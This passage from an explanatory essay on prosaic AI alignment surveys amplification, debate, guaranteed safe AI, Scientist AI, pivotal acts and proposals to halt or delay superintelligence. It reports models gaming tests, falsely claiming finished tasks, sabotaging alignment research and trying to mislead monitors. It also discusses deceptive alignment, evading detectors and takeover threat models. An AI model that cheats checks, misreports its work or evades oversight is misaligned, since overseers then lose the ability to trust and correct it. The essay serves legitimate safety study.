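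Hubinger's paper also considers ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulated world that rewards honesty and cooperation, with an inspection at the end. The outcome depends on which behaviour wins in that world, which is very hard to predict. The agents might cooperate with one another but not with people, or follow instructions only because this brings them resources. The inspection might catch a crude mistake in what they value, but Hubinger thought it unlikely to catch a model that was deceiving the inspectors. Amplification has a clearer target and includes inspections throughout training, but nobody knows whether people can divide hard problems finely enough.

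### What has become of the approach

Christiano also worked with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei on a related method called debate. One AI proposes an answer, another attacks it, and a human decides who won. Because the critic can choose any line of attack, it tests many more arguments than the judge could examine. Christiano thought amplification and debate would probably either both work or both fail. His main worry was that debate might not favour the truth even with an unbiased judge. He compared the judge to someone who knows no calculus and has to settle a dispute between two quantum physicists.

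Researchers now call such methods "scalable oversight". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, wrote that models were becoming capable enough that people might be able to get these methods working. Seven years after Christiano described amplification, it was still mainly a research project, and the alignment training of commercial models still relied heavily on people reviewing outputs and making corrections.

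One experiment offers some encouraging evidence. In it, people without much expertise supervised a stronger model with help from AI, which one critic of Hubinger's essay took as evidence that iterated amplification works. But the experiment tested a single step, and iterated amplification depends on many steps in a row, with each model learning from the one before.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They point out that the existing methods assume one person can judge each small question correctly. Experts will still disagree about some small questions, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a different model. Splitting up a problem is still useful if people judge the parts better than the whole, but whether they do in alignment research is an open question.

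By 2022, Christiano had moved to a narrower problem, in which an AI understands something about a plan's consequences but does not use that knowledge when answering an overseer's questions. In the flood example, the model might have learned from the data that the barrier would send water into the next town, but not mention this when asked about side effects.

### Yudkowsky's critique and Christiano's replies

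MIRI's pessimism starts with the concern that training a powerful network may produce unintended aims and ways of thinking that nobody understands. Christiano says MIRI's researchers thought that making such systems safe meant patching holes in something that was never going to work.

In March 2018 Yudkowsky published a long critique of amplification, with Christiano's replies. He liked the idea of imitating people exactly, because an exact copy of a decent person would also be decent. Training a system to get a high score gives no such guarantee. A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but no simple test can establish that the program does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory chips to send phone signals. A careful team therefore has to solve a new problem that a careless team can skip by training on the simple test. Yudkowsky thought such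 difficulties could plausibly add two years to a safe project.

But he did not think exact imitation was feasible. An AI that could faithfully copy a person's intelligence and character would probably have to be smarter than any human, and developers would first need a safe way to train it. An imitation that merely passes for human could still have faults that humans can't see.

Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible but said his plan did not depend on it. The plan relied on a smarter overseer with some insight into the model's thinking, and on methods for finding the situations in which the model would do most harm. If someone persuaded him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

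Yudkowsky also doubted that a team of aligned parts would be aligned as a whole. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following written rules. The man's taste in food can't influence a restaurant order he can't read. Similarly, copies that each work on a question for one day might be unable to apply their good intentions to a plan none of them understands.

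Yudkowsky imagined copies that begin the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that requires understanding calculus. If the copies succeeded only by following steps they did not understand, he thought something whose aims they had not chosen would be doing the inventing.

Christiano replied that he was not assuming aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation. He wanted to build weak agents that were free of misalignment, combine them without introducing any, and repeat the process. He admitted that a team could carry out a harmful optimisation without realising it, which would bring back the original problem. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide intellectual work, and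 he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

This reply is a fair answer to the Chinese Room, but it makes the plan depend on recognising harmful optimisation when it appears. Christiano listed the need to understand this better among the unsolved difficulties of his approach. He argued that MIRI's research faced the same difficulty and only postponed it.

Errors may also build up over many rounds. If each round has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody notices, the chance of getting through 20 rounds without one is

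0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, also learned from its own improved play, but the rules of Go determine who won, and this exposed its mistakes. Yudkowsky pointed out that amplification has no such outside score. Christiano expected that people who could think for long enough would reach good enough answers. If so, later rounds might correct earlier mistakes, which the calculation assumes never happens.

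Christiano also stressed that each step would be small, because developers would always have an aligned system nearly as capable as the one they were training. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris guessed that Yudkowsky would agree that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very helpful for building one with an IQ of 200, but would think it unlikely that developers could get that far. On this view, even the first step needs a learning process so powerful that it might produce something with its own aims.

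Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed how much slower a safe method could be than an unsafe one. An early version of the plan compared the predictions of about a million AIs to find the dishonest ones. Yudkowsky said he could start to take an interest in a safe method that was about 20 times slower, but not a million times slower. Christiano, though he was the proponent of amplification, set a stricter standard and considered even a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless. He had already become pessimistic about the early version.

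### Whether weak systems can reveal how strong ones fail

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that people must succeed on the first really dangerous attempt, because failure would leave nobody to try again, and that they can't all retreat to solving safe, easy problems. He cited AlphaZero as a reason not to expect AI to stay at the human level for long, since it surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing itself. He also expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations further than its alignment would.

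One reply to the list was that developers can raise the stakes gradually, giving each system slightly more independence than the last and having each one supervise its successor. Then no system has to behave well in circumstances very different from those its developers have already seen. But this helps only if problems become visible before they become catastrophic.

In 2022, Christiano responded by calling for more humility about declaring approaches doomed. One of his examples was Yudkowsky's 2018 claim that imitating people well was a huge demand, which Christiano thought looked much worse after progress in language modelling. Language models now imitate human writing closely without being superintelligent, which weakens the argument that only a dangerous AI could do it. But fluent writing does not show whether an imitation would also keep a person's good character when thousands of copies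 work together.

Christiano's 2016 point that an impossibility claim has to rule out every possible approach holds regardless of the method used. According to AI Impacts, he also did not think the small number of solved safety problems was much evidence that such problems are hard. People often compare AI training to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. Christiano answered that people who tried to breed animals slightly smarter than humans could probably also make them friendly and docile. These replies are good reasons to keep looking for a method, but weaker reasons to expect to find one. In 2018 he thought success was somewhat more likely than not.

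In December 2022 Christiano discussed the problem with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour thought alignment researchers would struggle to tell whether they were making progress, because their central concepts are abstract and hard to measure. Christiano thought they could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory and measure whether a remedy worked. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. He saw a more than 50% chance that researchers could study "deceptive alignment" in the same way, if it became a problem at all. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later.

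Alfour also asked how a supervising AI could judge a dangerous plan if it had never trained on one. In Christiano's design, the planner and the supervisor share one network and have the same information. Christiano saw no obvious reason why the supervisor could not generalize to a new kind of plan if the planner could.

Alfour's other concern was about systems that extend beyond a single network. An AI that keeps notes on the internet stores part of its thinking where tools for reading networks can't detect it. He and Christiano agreed that even a pencil and paper could let a model do kinds of thinking that don't occur inside the model alone. Such a system might disempower humanity without representing that aim anywhere in its network. Christiano broadly accepted that common safety techniques would not help with this. He thought the supervisor should catch the problem earlier, when judging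 the plan that would create such a system.

Christiano described an experimental result that he thought would alarm AI companies. An overseer corrects an AI that tries to cheat, so the AI behaves well until it is capable enough to incapacitate the overseer. It then does so, without any failed attempts in between. A small, harmless version of this experiment could demonstrate the danger Yudkowsky described. But Christiano acknowledged that training might remove bad behaviour only up to the human level, so that the failure would appear later, in a system too capable to test safely.

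### Hubinger in 2025

By late 2025 Hubinger considered most language models pretty well aligned, but he remained very worried about later ones. People could still understand what the models were doing by reading a record of their actions, so nobody had yet faced the hard problem of overseeing something smarter than themselves. Jan Leike made the same point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, saying that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode".

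In early 2024 Hubinger had estimated the chance of a catastrophe from each of three sources of inner misalignment. His 2025 essay reviewed what had happened since:

| Source of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Training brings out a bad character | 10–15% | Has happened, but in forms that are easy to detect |
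| Training on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Has hardly been tested, and remains the main worry |

The second risk comes from the many characters a language model learns to imitate. A weak model can play a villain from a film but can't convincingly play a superintelligence. Reinforcement learning favours characters that do well, so a more capable model may move towards characters that are cleverer and better at hiding their aims. Hubinger thought that models were playing the film-villain type when they sometimes attempted crude blackmail in tests.

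The third risk could appear if developers train an AI to run a business for years. This training would reward the AI for gathering money and influence, and may turn it into an agent with lasting goals. Such an agent would have a reason to fake good behaviour so that training did not change its goals, and if it did fake good behaviour, training would no longer correct them.

One critic of the essay thought alignment would be much easier because people can fail many times and learn from each failure. He expected progress to be gradual, so he thought no single new model could take over the world. Aligned models could then supervise slightly stronger ones, starting with models that already behave well. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, but pointed out that a misaligned model that couldn't take over by itself could still help build its successor and align the successor with its own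 goals instead of people's.

The critic also expected models to keep thinking largely as humans do and to accept correction if developers had taught them to, and thought monitoring tools could catch the exceptions. Hubinger agreed that this described current models fairly well, but he worried that long tasks would reward seeking power so strongly that only models that sought it would score well. Detecting a problem also might not help developers fix it. If they trained a model until their detector no longer found the problem, they might only have taught the model to avoid the detector.

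How far each model outpaces its overseer depends on how one measures ability. If the length of the tasks models can do doubles each generation, from one hour to two, four and eight, the difference between successive models grows from one hour to four, but the ratio stays at two. Hubinger treated this as a growing gap. Another commenter, who had worked on Epoch's Capabilities Index, replied that benchmark scores had risen steadily, which suggests a constant gap. Nobody knows which measure better predicts whether one model can oversee the next, and experiments on oversight would be better evidence than either measure.

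### Reward hacking and its effects

Models often cheat when they can't succeed honestly. Bowkis and colleagues report that on coding tasks designed to be impossible, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures can't be used to predict how often the models cheat in ordinary work, where most tasks have a solution, but they show that training has not made the models reliably prefer to admit failure.

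More worryingly, learning to cheat can change a model's behaviour more broadly. According to Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, models trained in coding environments used for real products learned to sabotage alignment research in controlled experiments. Hubinger likewise reported that training in such environments had produced severe misalignment when reward hacking was present, and he thought this could happen without anyone trying to make the model bad.

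One explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating brings out a character that cheats and also does other harmful things. In a remedy based on this idea, called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the test is allowed, so that doing so no longer implies bad character. This can reduce the other harmful behavior, but the model may still learn to exploit tests.

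These experiments are strong evidence that inner misalignment can arise from ordinary training, but much weaker evidence about how it would look in a stronger system, because researchers caught it in models that often wrote down their bad intentions. A model that sabotages research by reversing the sign of one result may not need to write anything down. The critics replied that careful cross-checking would force such a model to plan more to avoid being caught. The attack by OpenAI's agents on an outside company in July 2026 showed that dangerous behaviour can arise in company tests without anyone asking for it.

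### A trial of automated alignment researchers

If current models can do alignment research, they might find safe methods that people have not found. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a test of this at Anthropic on ten known faults, including deception, flattery of users and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to retrain a small, openly available model. They worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method could use one processor for about 30 minutes and could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

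The agents tried to improve several benchmarks at once. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the retraining had covered:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The evaluators then took the geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that covers 60%, 60% and 7.5% of the distance on three benchmarks scores 30%, compared with an ordinary average of 42.5%. A method that leaves any benchmark no better than before scores zero. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced scores for knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

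For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in most cases they also reduced the faults in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But much of a fault could remain. In two runs on the tendency to flatter users, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

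Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours for each. On the seven faults the researchers worked on, the agents took 6.4 hours on average to find a better method. Running five agents for that long at $4 an hour each would cost about $130 in model fees, while paying a person $150 an hour for eight hours would cost $1,200. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

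In a further experiment, closer to what amplification requires, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. However, the two models were only two points apart on Epoch's index, and the score covers only the ten faults studied.

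The agents also tried to cheat. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping to get a better score by luck, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as results came from cheating. They warn that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might tamper with the scores.

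They chose faults that already have good tests. A new or very rare fault would have no such tests, and researchers could run far fewer experiments on one that appears only after days of work. Hubinger adds that researchers can't leave the hard problems entirely to AI, because they have to know what to ask it for and whether it has succeeded.

### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI argue that automated research could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. This research is meant to estimate the chance that the next system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers have to judge how much their indirect tests reveal. If AIs are trained to produce research that reviewers approve of, their remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

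Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten studies find nothing wrong. Each would do so for certain if the model were safe, and with a 30% chance if it were scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to

0.3¹⁰ / (1 + 0.3¹⁰) ≈ 0.0006%

Suppose that all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how models think, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false, in which case every study would find nothing wrong whatever the model was like. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9%, roughly 15,000 times higher than if the studies' errors were independent. The combined estimate can therefore be badly wrong even if every study is competent.

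Using AIs as researchers makes this more likely because copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots. Amplification has the same weakness, since the overseer consults copies of one model. Bowkis and colleagues say that neither amplification nor debate has a satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

Researchers could run some of the proposed experiments before AI becomes superhuman. In one, beginners in a subject would judge difficult research with AI assistance, and experts would check their verdicts. In another, one team would hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team would look for them with AI help. If assisted beginners regularly reached the right verdicts, even when their assistants shared a blind spot, that would be the kind of evidence for amplification that Christiano wanted in 2018. If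 convincing errors kept getting through, developers would have little reason to trust the same methods on a system that no expert could check.

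## Positions that give up one of the conditions

People who doubt that AI can be prosaic, safe and competitive at once usually propose giving up one of these conditions, but never safety. Some would build AI by other methods, some would accept that a safe system will be weaker or slower than others, and some would try to stop everyone from building the dangerous kind for a while.

| Position | What it gives up | What has to be true |
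|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Known learning methods, and matching their efficiency | The theory arrives before powerful AI does, and developers use it |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Trusting a system because it did well in training | Somebody can describe the relevant part of the world accurately enough to prove things about it |
| Scientist AI | Matching agents at everything they do | Good predictions are enough for the work that matters |
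| Pivotal act | Matching rivals at more than one task | One project has a long enough lead |
| Halt or long delay | Building superintelligence soon | States can agree, and can catch anyone who cheats |

### Agent foundations

MIRI's early research aimed to understand agents well enough that developers would not have to guess at an AI's motives after training it. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists four problems under "highly reliable agent designs": realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and "Vingean reflection", or how an agent can trust a smarter successor whose decisions it cannot predict.

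The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π illustrates logical uncertainty. No computer can work it out, so a sensible reasoner would give a 10% chance that it is a 7. But the digit follows from the definition of π, and standard probability theory requires certainty about anything that follows from what one already knows. MIRI's "logical induction" describes mathematically how a reasoner can hold sensible probabilities about such claims before anyone proves them.

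MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes the aim of this work as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. The work was not meant to produce a product design. In Yudkowsky's analogy, people who want to land on the Moon but have no calculus or Newtonian mechanics need to clear up their ideas before choosing a rocket. MIRI suspected that concepts such as "optimisation" and "aiming" were still too vague for anyone to direct a very powerful system precisely enough. It also thought that even if researchers made today's systems much more robust, a general AI built on similar principles would remain too opaque to align.

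In 2017 MIRI started a more ambitious, mostly secret project to find a new basis for optimisation that would apply as broadly as gradient descent but be transparent from the start. MIRI did not try to match machine learning on computational efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment, so the project gave up competitiveness as well as known methods. MIRI hoped to pass its understanding on to whoever was about to build general AI.

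A defender of prosaic alignment would ask why developers would switch to a slower method when gradient descent already worked. Christiano also thought MIRI's theory only postponed the hard problem. If any important part of an agent designed on paper uses large-scale learning, that part may still acquire aims its designers did not choose.

The 2017 project did not last long enough to test either objection. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, but progress was too slow for the time he thought was left. The failure is fairly good evidence that a small group cannot quickly replace gradient descent. It is weaker evidence against the older theoretical work, which MIRI continued alongside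 the project. However, MIRI later closed its Agent Foundations team as well, according to *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) by abramdemski, who lost his job as a result.

Some of the theory has continued to develop, including Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which deals with an agent whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Put very simply, the agent considers a whole set K of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the action a whose expected value is best in the worst case:

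max over a of [ min over p in K of E_p(value of a) ]

Suppose one crop earns 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 4. If the farmer knows only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 80%, the first crop's expected earnings could be as low as 3, so a rule that compares worst cases chooses the second. This rule gives an agent some protection against its own ignorance, which matters because no AI can consider a complete description of the world it is part of. But the rule is still far from a system anyone could deploy.

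### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, a group that included David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed "guaranteed safe AI", a different use of mathematics that has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

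Take an AI that controls an insulin pump. The world model consists of equations for how food and insulin change a patient's blood sugar. The specification sets a level below which blood sugar must not fall. The verifier has to show that no dose the controller might choose, after any meal the model allows, is likely to break that limit. For a controller π, a world model W and a tolerated risk ε, it must prove that

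P_W(harm | π) ≤ ε

If the model's estimate of the risk is wrong by at most δ, the most the proof can promise about the actual patient is

P(harm | π) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the guarantee only limits the risk to about 1%, however rigorous the proof. For instance, the model may have left out exercise, which also lowers blood sugar.

The world model is the hardest part in most ambitious uses. The verifier needs a lot of computation, but AI can search for proofs, and a small, trustworthy program can check them. Developers can also avoid proving anything about a huge network by having it design a simpler controller and verifying only the controller. The specification is easy to write for blood sugar control and very hard to write for "do not harm people", though engineers can start with narrow limits. But a world model for an AI that runs a company would have to cover markets,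 laws and other people's plans, and nobody has equations for these that are accurate to within a small δ.

Guaranteed safety can still use prosaic components, with machine learning supplying the controller and perhaps much of the world model. It differs from prosaic alignment in relying on verification for its confidence that a system is safe. A defender of prosaic alignment can accept the approach wherever good models exist and point out that a rival will deploy an unverified AI everywhere else. Supporters of guaranteed safety hope that AI will make modelling much easier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a more mathematical kind of AI, about which people can prove things, as the best-case result of a decade of alignment research by billions of AI workers. By that account, guaranteed safety for general systems is a goal that developers cannot yet reach.

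### Scientist AI

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the founder of LawZero, proposed with colleagues in 2025 to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. One part would generate theories that could account for the available observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system is supposed to treat people's writing as evidence and estimate whether what they say is true, whereas a language model learns to write what a person would write.

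It does not rely on its favourite theory alone. It weights the answer from each theory T by how likely the theory is:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | T) × P(T | data)

Suppose a drug's risk of serious harm is 1% if one theory is right and 30% if another is. The first theory has an 80% chance of being right, and the second has a 20% chance. The combined risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%. A system that considered only the more likely theory would report 1%.

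Scientist AI is still prosaic by Christiano's test, because developers would train neural networks against a score to approximate these probabilities. The proposal changes the training objective and restricts the system's task, but inner alignment remains a problem. LawZero argues that an honest predictor would be safe, but its arguments do not settle whether such a predictor could compete.

A predictor probably couldn't compete on its own, because customers pay for agents that finish the work. Customers could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve a goal and then carrying out that action. This would make it more competitive but remove the reason for trusting it.

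Bengio's other suggestion is to use the predictor as a guardrail that estimates how likely each of an agent's proposed actions is to cause harm and blocks the risky ones. The predictor then does not have to replace the agent, and the tax consists of the extra computation and the useful actions it blocks. The difficulty is that the risk estimates must be very precise when an agent takes many actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the guardrail permits a 1-in-10,000 risk of serious harm from each, there could be as many as 36 such harms a year. A limit of one in a billion would reduce this to about one in 2,700 years, but the predictor would have to recognise one-in-a-billion risks of events that may never have happened before.

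### A pivotal act

A safe system that can't match its rivals at everything might still perform one task that removes the need to compete with them. MIRI's research aimed at AI that could safely perform limited tasks, and Yudkowsky wanted one of those tasks to be a "pivotal act" of this kind. His best-known illustration is an AI that destroys the world's graphics processors, the chips developers use to train neural networks. Kosoy prefers the term "AI defence system" because it leaves open what form the protection would take.

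Such a system could need a hundred times as much computation as a comparable unsafe AI and be useless for running a shop. But it has to act before anyone else builds something dangerous. If safety work delays the project by d, carrying out the act takes a, and the project is ahead by L, it needs

d + a < L

This condition does not include economic parity. Yudkowsky once guessed that safety could add two years to a careful project. In an August 2026 conversation with Lawfare, a legal publication, Kokotajlo estimated that American companies were about six months ahead of Chinese ones. The leading American companies are even closer to one another. On those figures, the delay would be much longer than the lead, so the plan would fail even if someone could align the system. It needs either a sudden jump that puts one project far ahead or an act that requires much less safety work than Yudkowsky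 expected.

Christiano disputes the idea that aligned AI would have to make a single decisive contribution. He expects many actors to have similar AI, and thinks aligned systems would lower the danger through many ordinary contributions, such as doing alignment research, demonstrating risks convincingly, and using up opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise exploit to grow.

Announcing a plan to end the race could also make the race worse, because a state that expects a foreign company to disable its computers has a strong reason to build powerful AI first. In the race model, this raises enmity and lowers the level of safety a leader can maintain without losing its lead. By 2024 MIRI was putting its main effort into persuading governments to stop the race by agreement.

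### MIRI's international halt

In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments. The release of ChatGPT had made officials more willing to discuss extinction. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky also thought that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted a halt long enough for people to become smarter, for instance by uploading human minds, and then solve alignment.

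*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal in detail. Scher and colleagues accept the argument from competition completely and cite Armstrong and colleagues' race model. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that another country would probably catch up within a couple of years if the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere. Christiano sees this competition as a reason to make safe AI competitive, but Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to make AI safe, so they see it as a reason for a halt that covers every country.

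The agreement would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal. This is only about three times what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model freely.

People could go on using existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (advanced AI chips) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would reach the lower limit in about two weeks and the upper limit in about four years.

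The most controversial part is a ban on research into better algorithms, and the numbers show why it is there. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After n years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations takes

10²⁴ / 3ⁿ

This reaches 10²² after about 4.2 years. The sixteen unmonitored chips could then do in two weeks what would have taken them four years. A single invention can shorten that time considerably. According to the same research, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues admit that they dislike restricting research, but they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could therefore reveal most violations, in their view.

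Scher and colleagues reject the objection that states should wait to pause until AI is more obviously dangerous. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that stopping late is harder. Once a model that can cause a catastrophe exists, inspectors have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. Chips also spread while states wait, and governments may build secret data centres.

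Another objection is that a pause of a few years would be enough if AIs did the alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work for a sufficiently cautious developer, but call it an irresponsible gamble because early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem and more capable ones may not try to.

Prosaic alignment would still be relevant during a halt. The proposed conditions for ending the halt include an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, and existing models would be the obvious thing for it to work on, since nobody could train larger ones. Christiano would add that a competitive safe design makes any treaty easier to keep. A reader of MIRI's announcement worried that it would gain little political influence but discourage people from doing technical research.

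Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither America nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They suggest working towards one in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Plan A and the delay to 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a delay that still lets AI progress. In this scenario, published in July 2026, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but an agreement between America and China postpones it to 2040. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, compared five options for a president in the late 2020s:

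- **Plan D** is to race as fast as possible.
- **Plan C** is to slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China.
- **Plan B** adds measures to slow China against its will, from stricter export controls to sabotage or missile strikes.
- **Plan A** is a verified agreement to proceed slowly and openly.
- **Plan S** is to shut everything down.

Under Plan A, countries publish how they train their models and move nearly all advanced chips to data centres that foreign inspectors can visit. Some centres would only serve customers, whose conversations would stay private. These centres would be very inefficient for training because the connections between their chips would be slow. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo's team estimated that verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped with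 some of the writing, reports an estimate that the parties could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive.

The parties would raise a common limit on AI's abilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Safety at that point would depend mainly on keeping the AIs in guarded data centres while they worked on alignment. This plan is much closer to Christiano's position than MIRI's halt is. The same companies would train the AIs, probably with descendants of current methods, and a safe design would only have to compete with other designs under the same limit.

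Kokotajlo described what he called "safety taxes" in almost the same terms as Christiano. Just as a car can't be safe if its maker spends nothing on seat belts, he thought a superintelligence probably couldn't be aligned while being developed at maximum speed. He thought a few months' delay would not be enough, because a misaligned AI could hide its failures until it was too late to correct them. Christiano wanted to make the tax so small that nobody would mind it, whereas Plan A imposes it on all the leading developers at once.

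A delay has dangers of its own. Arms-control agreements often collapse within a decade or two, and the world would have many more chips by then. Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much computation makes AI research about three times as fast, so speed grows roughly as

C^0.48

If the stock of chips grew a hundredfold under the agreement and the agreement then failed, research would go about nine times as fast, so a final race that would have lasted a year would be over in six weeks. Plan A would guard against this by making the new data centres easy to destroy, so that everyone would return to roughly the chips they started with if the agreement broke down. This assumes that governments would destroy very valuable property during a crisis, and that neither side would strike early.

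Somebody also has to interpret what technical monitoring finds, such as whether missing chips are an accounting error or a secret project. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted the politics even more, asking why a government that believed superintelligence was coming would leave it in private hands instead of taking over the companies.

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens. These figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. He was encouraged in August 2026 when 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition for governments to have the power to slow AI down, and OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. He had also come to think that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

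### Prosers and Poets

Kosoy divides people who worry about AI takeover into "Prosers", named after prosaic alignment, and "Poets". Christiano is a Proser and Yudkowsky is more or less a Poet. Prosers tend to be more optimistic, expect gradual progress, and want to reproduce problems in the laboratory and fix them through experiments. Poets tend to expect sudden jumps and want to solve problems on paper before they appear in real systems. Kosoy considers herself a Poet, but stresses that hardly anyone thinks the other side's research is worthless.

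Part of this split is about evidence. If progress is gradual, researchers will have years to experiment on systems very like the dangerous ones. If one project suddenly gets far ahead, experiments will reveal less and a pivotal act becomes more plausible. Kosoy suggests a reason why the smooth progress of recent years might not settle the matter. Suppose that AI helps to improve AI, so that ability grows along a hyperbola, and that a new kind of AI designed for self-improvement follows another one. With invented numbers, and t in years, the two curves could be

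A(t) = 1 / (20 − t) and B(t) = 0.1 / (8 − t)

B starts out far behind and overtakes A after 6.7 years. At that moment ability starts growing ten times as fast, though it does not jump, and the time left before it goes to infinity falls from 13.3 years to 1.3. Someone who measured only A would have seen no warning. This shows that a steady trend is compatible with a sudden change, but not that a curve like B exists.

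Kosoy's own forecasts also show that the Poets' opinions don't have to go together. She thinks current AI lacks several important ingredients, so she expects transformative AI later than Christiano or Yudkowsky does. This is partly why she is more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

The rest of the disagreement is about who has to prove what. Christiano thinks that people who call prosaic alignment infeasible have to rule out every possible method. Poets think that people who want to build a superintelligence have to explain why it will be safe. Kosoy thinks Christiano has not answered Yudkowsky's argument that ignorance should make people more worried when success requires hitting a narrow target. In Yudkowsky's example, something a rocket's designers have overlooked is far more likely to make the rocket explode than to save fuel. Both demands are reasonable, and both can go unmet. If neither is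 met, nobody has shown that alignment is impossible or that a particular system is safe, and further experiments may not narrow the disagreement.

The rocket argument is a strong reason for caution, but it also applies to political plans, since a treaty can fail in ways its designers overlooked. Scher and colleagues apply an absolute standard, under which even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Kokotajlo compares Plan A to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but recommends it because he considers every alternative worse. He and MIRI could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to go ahead.
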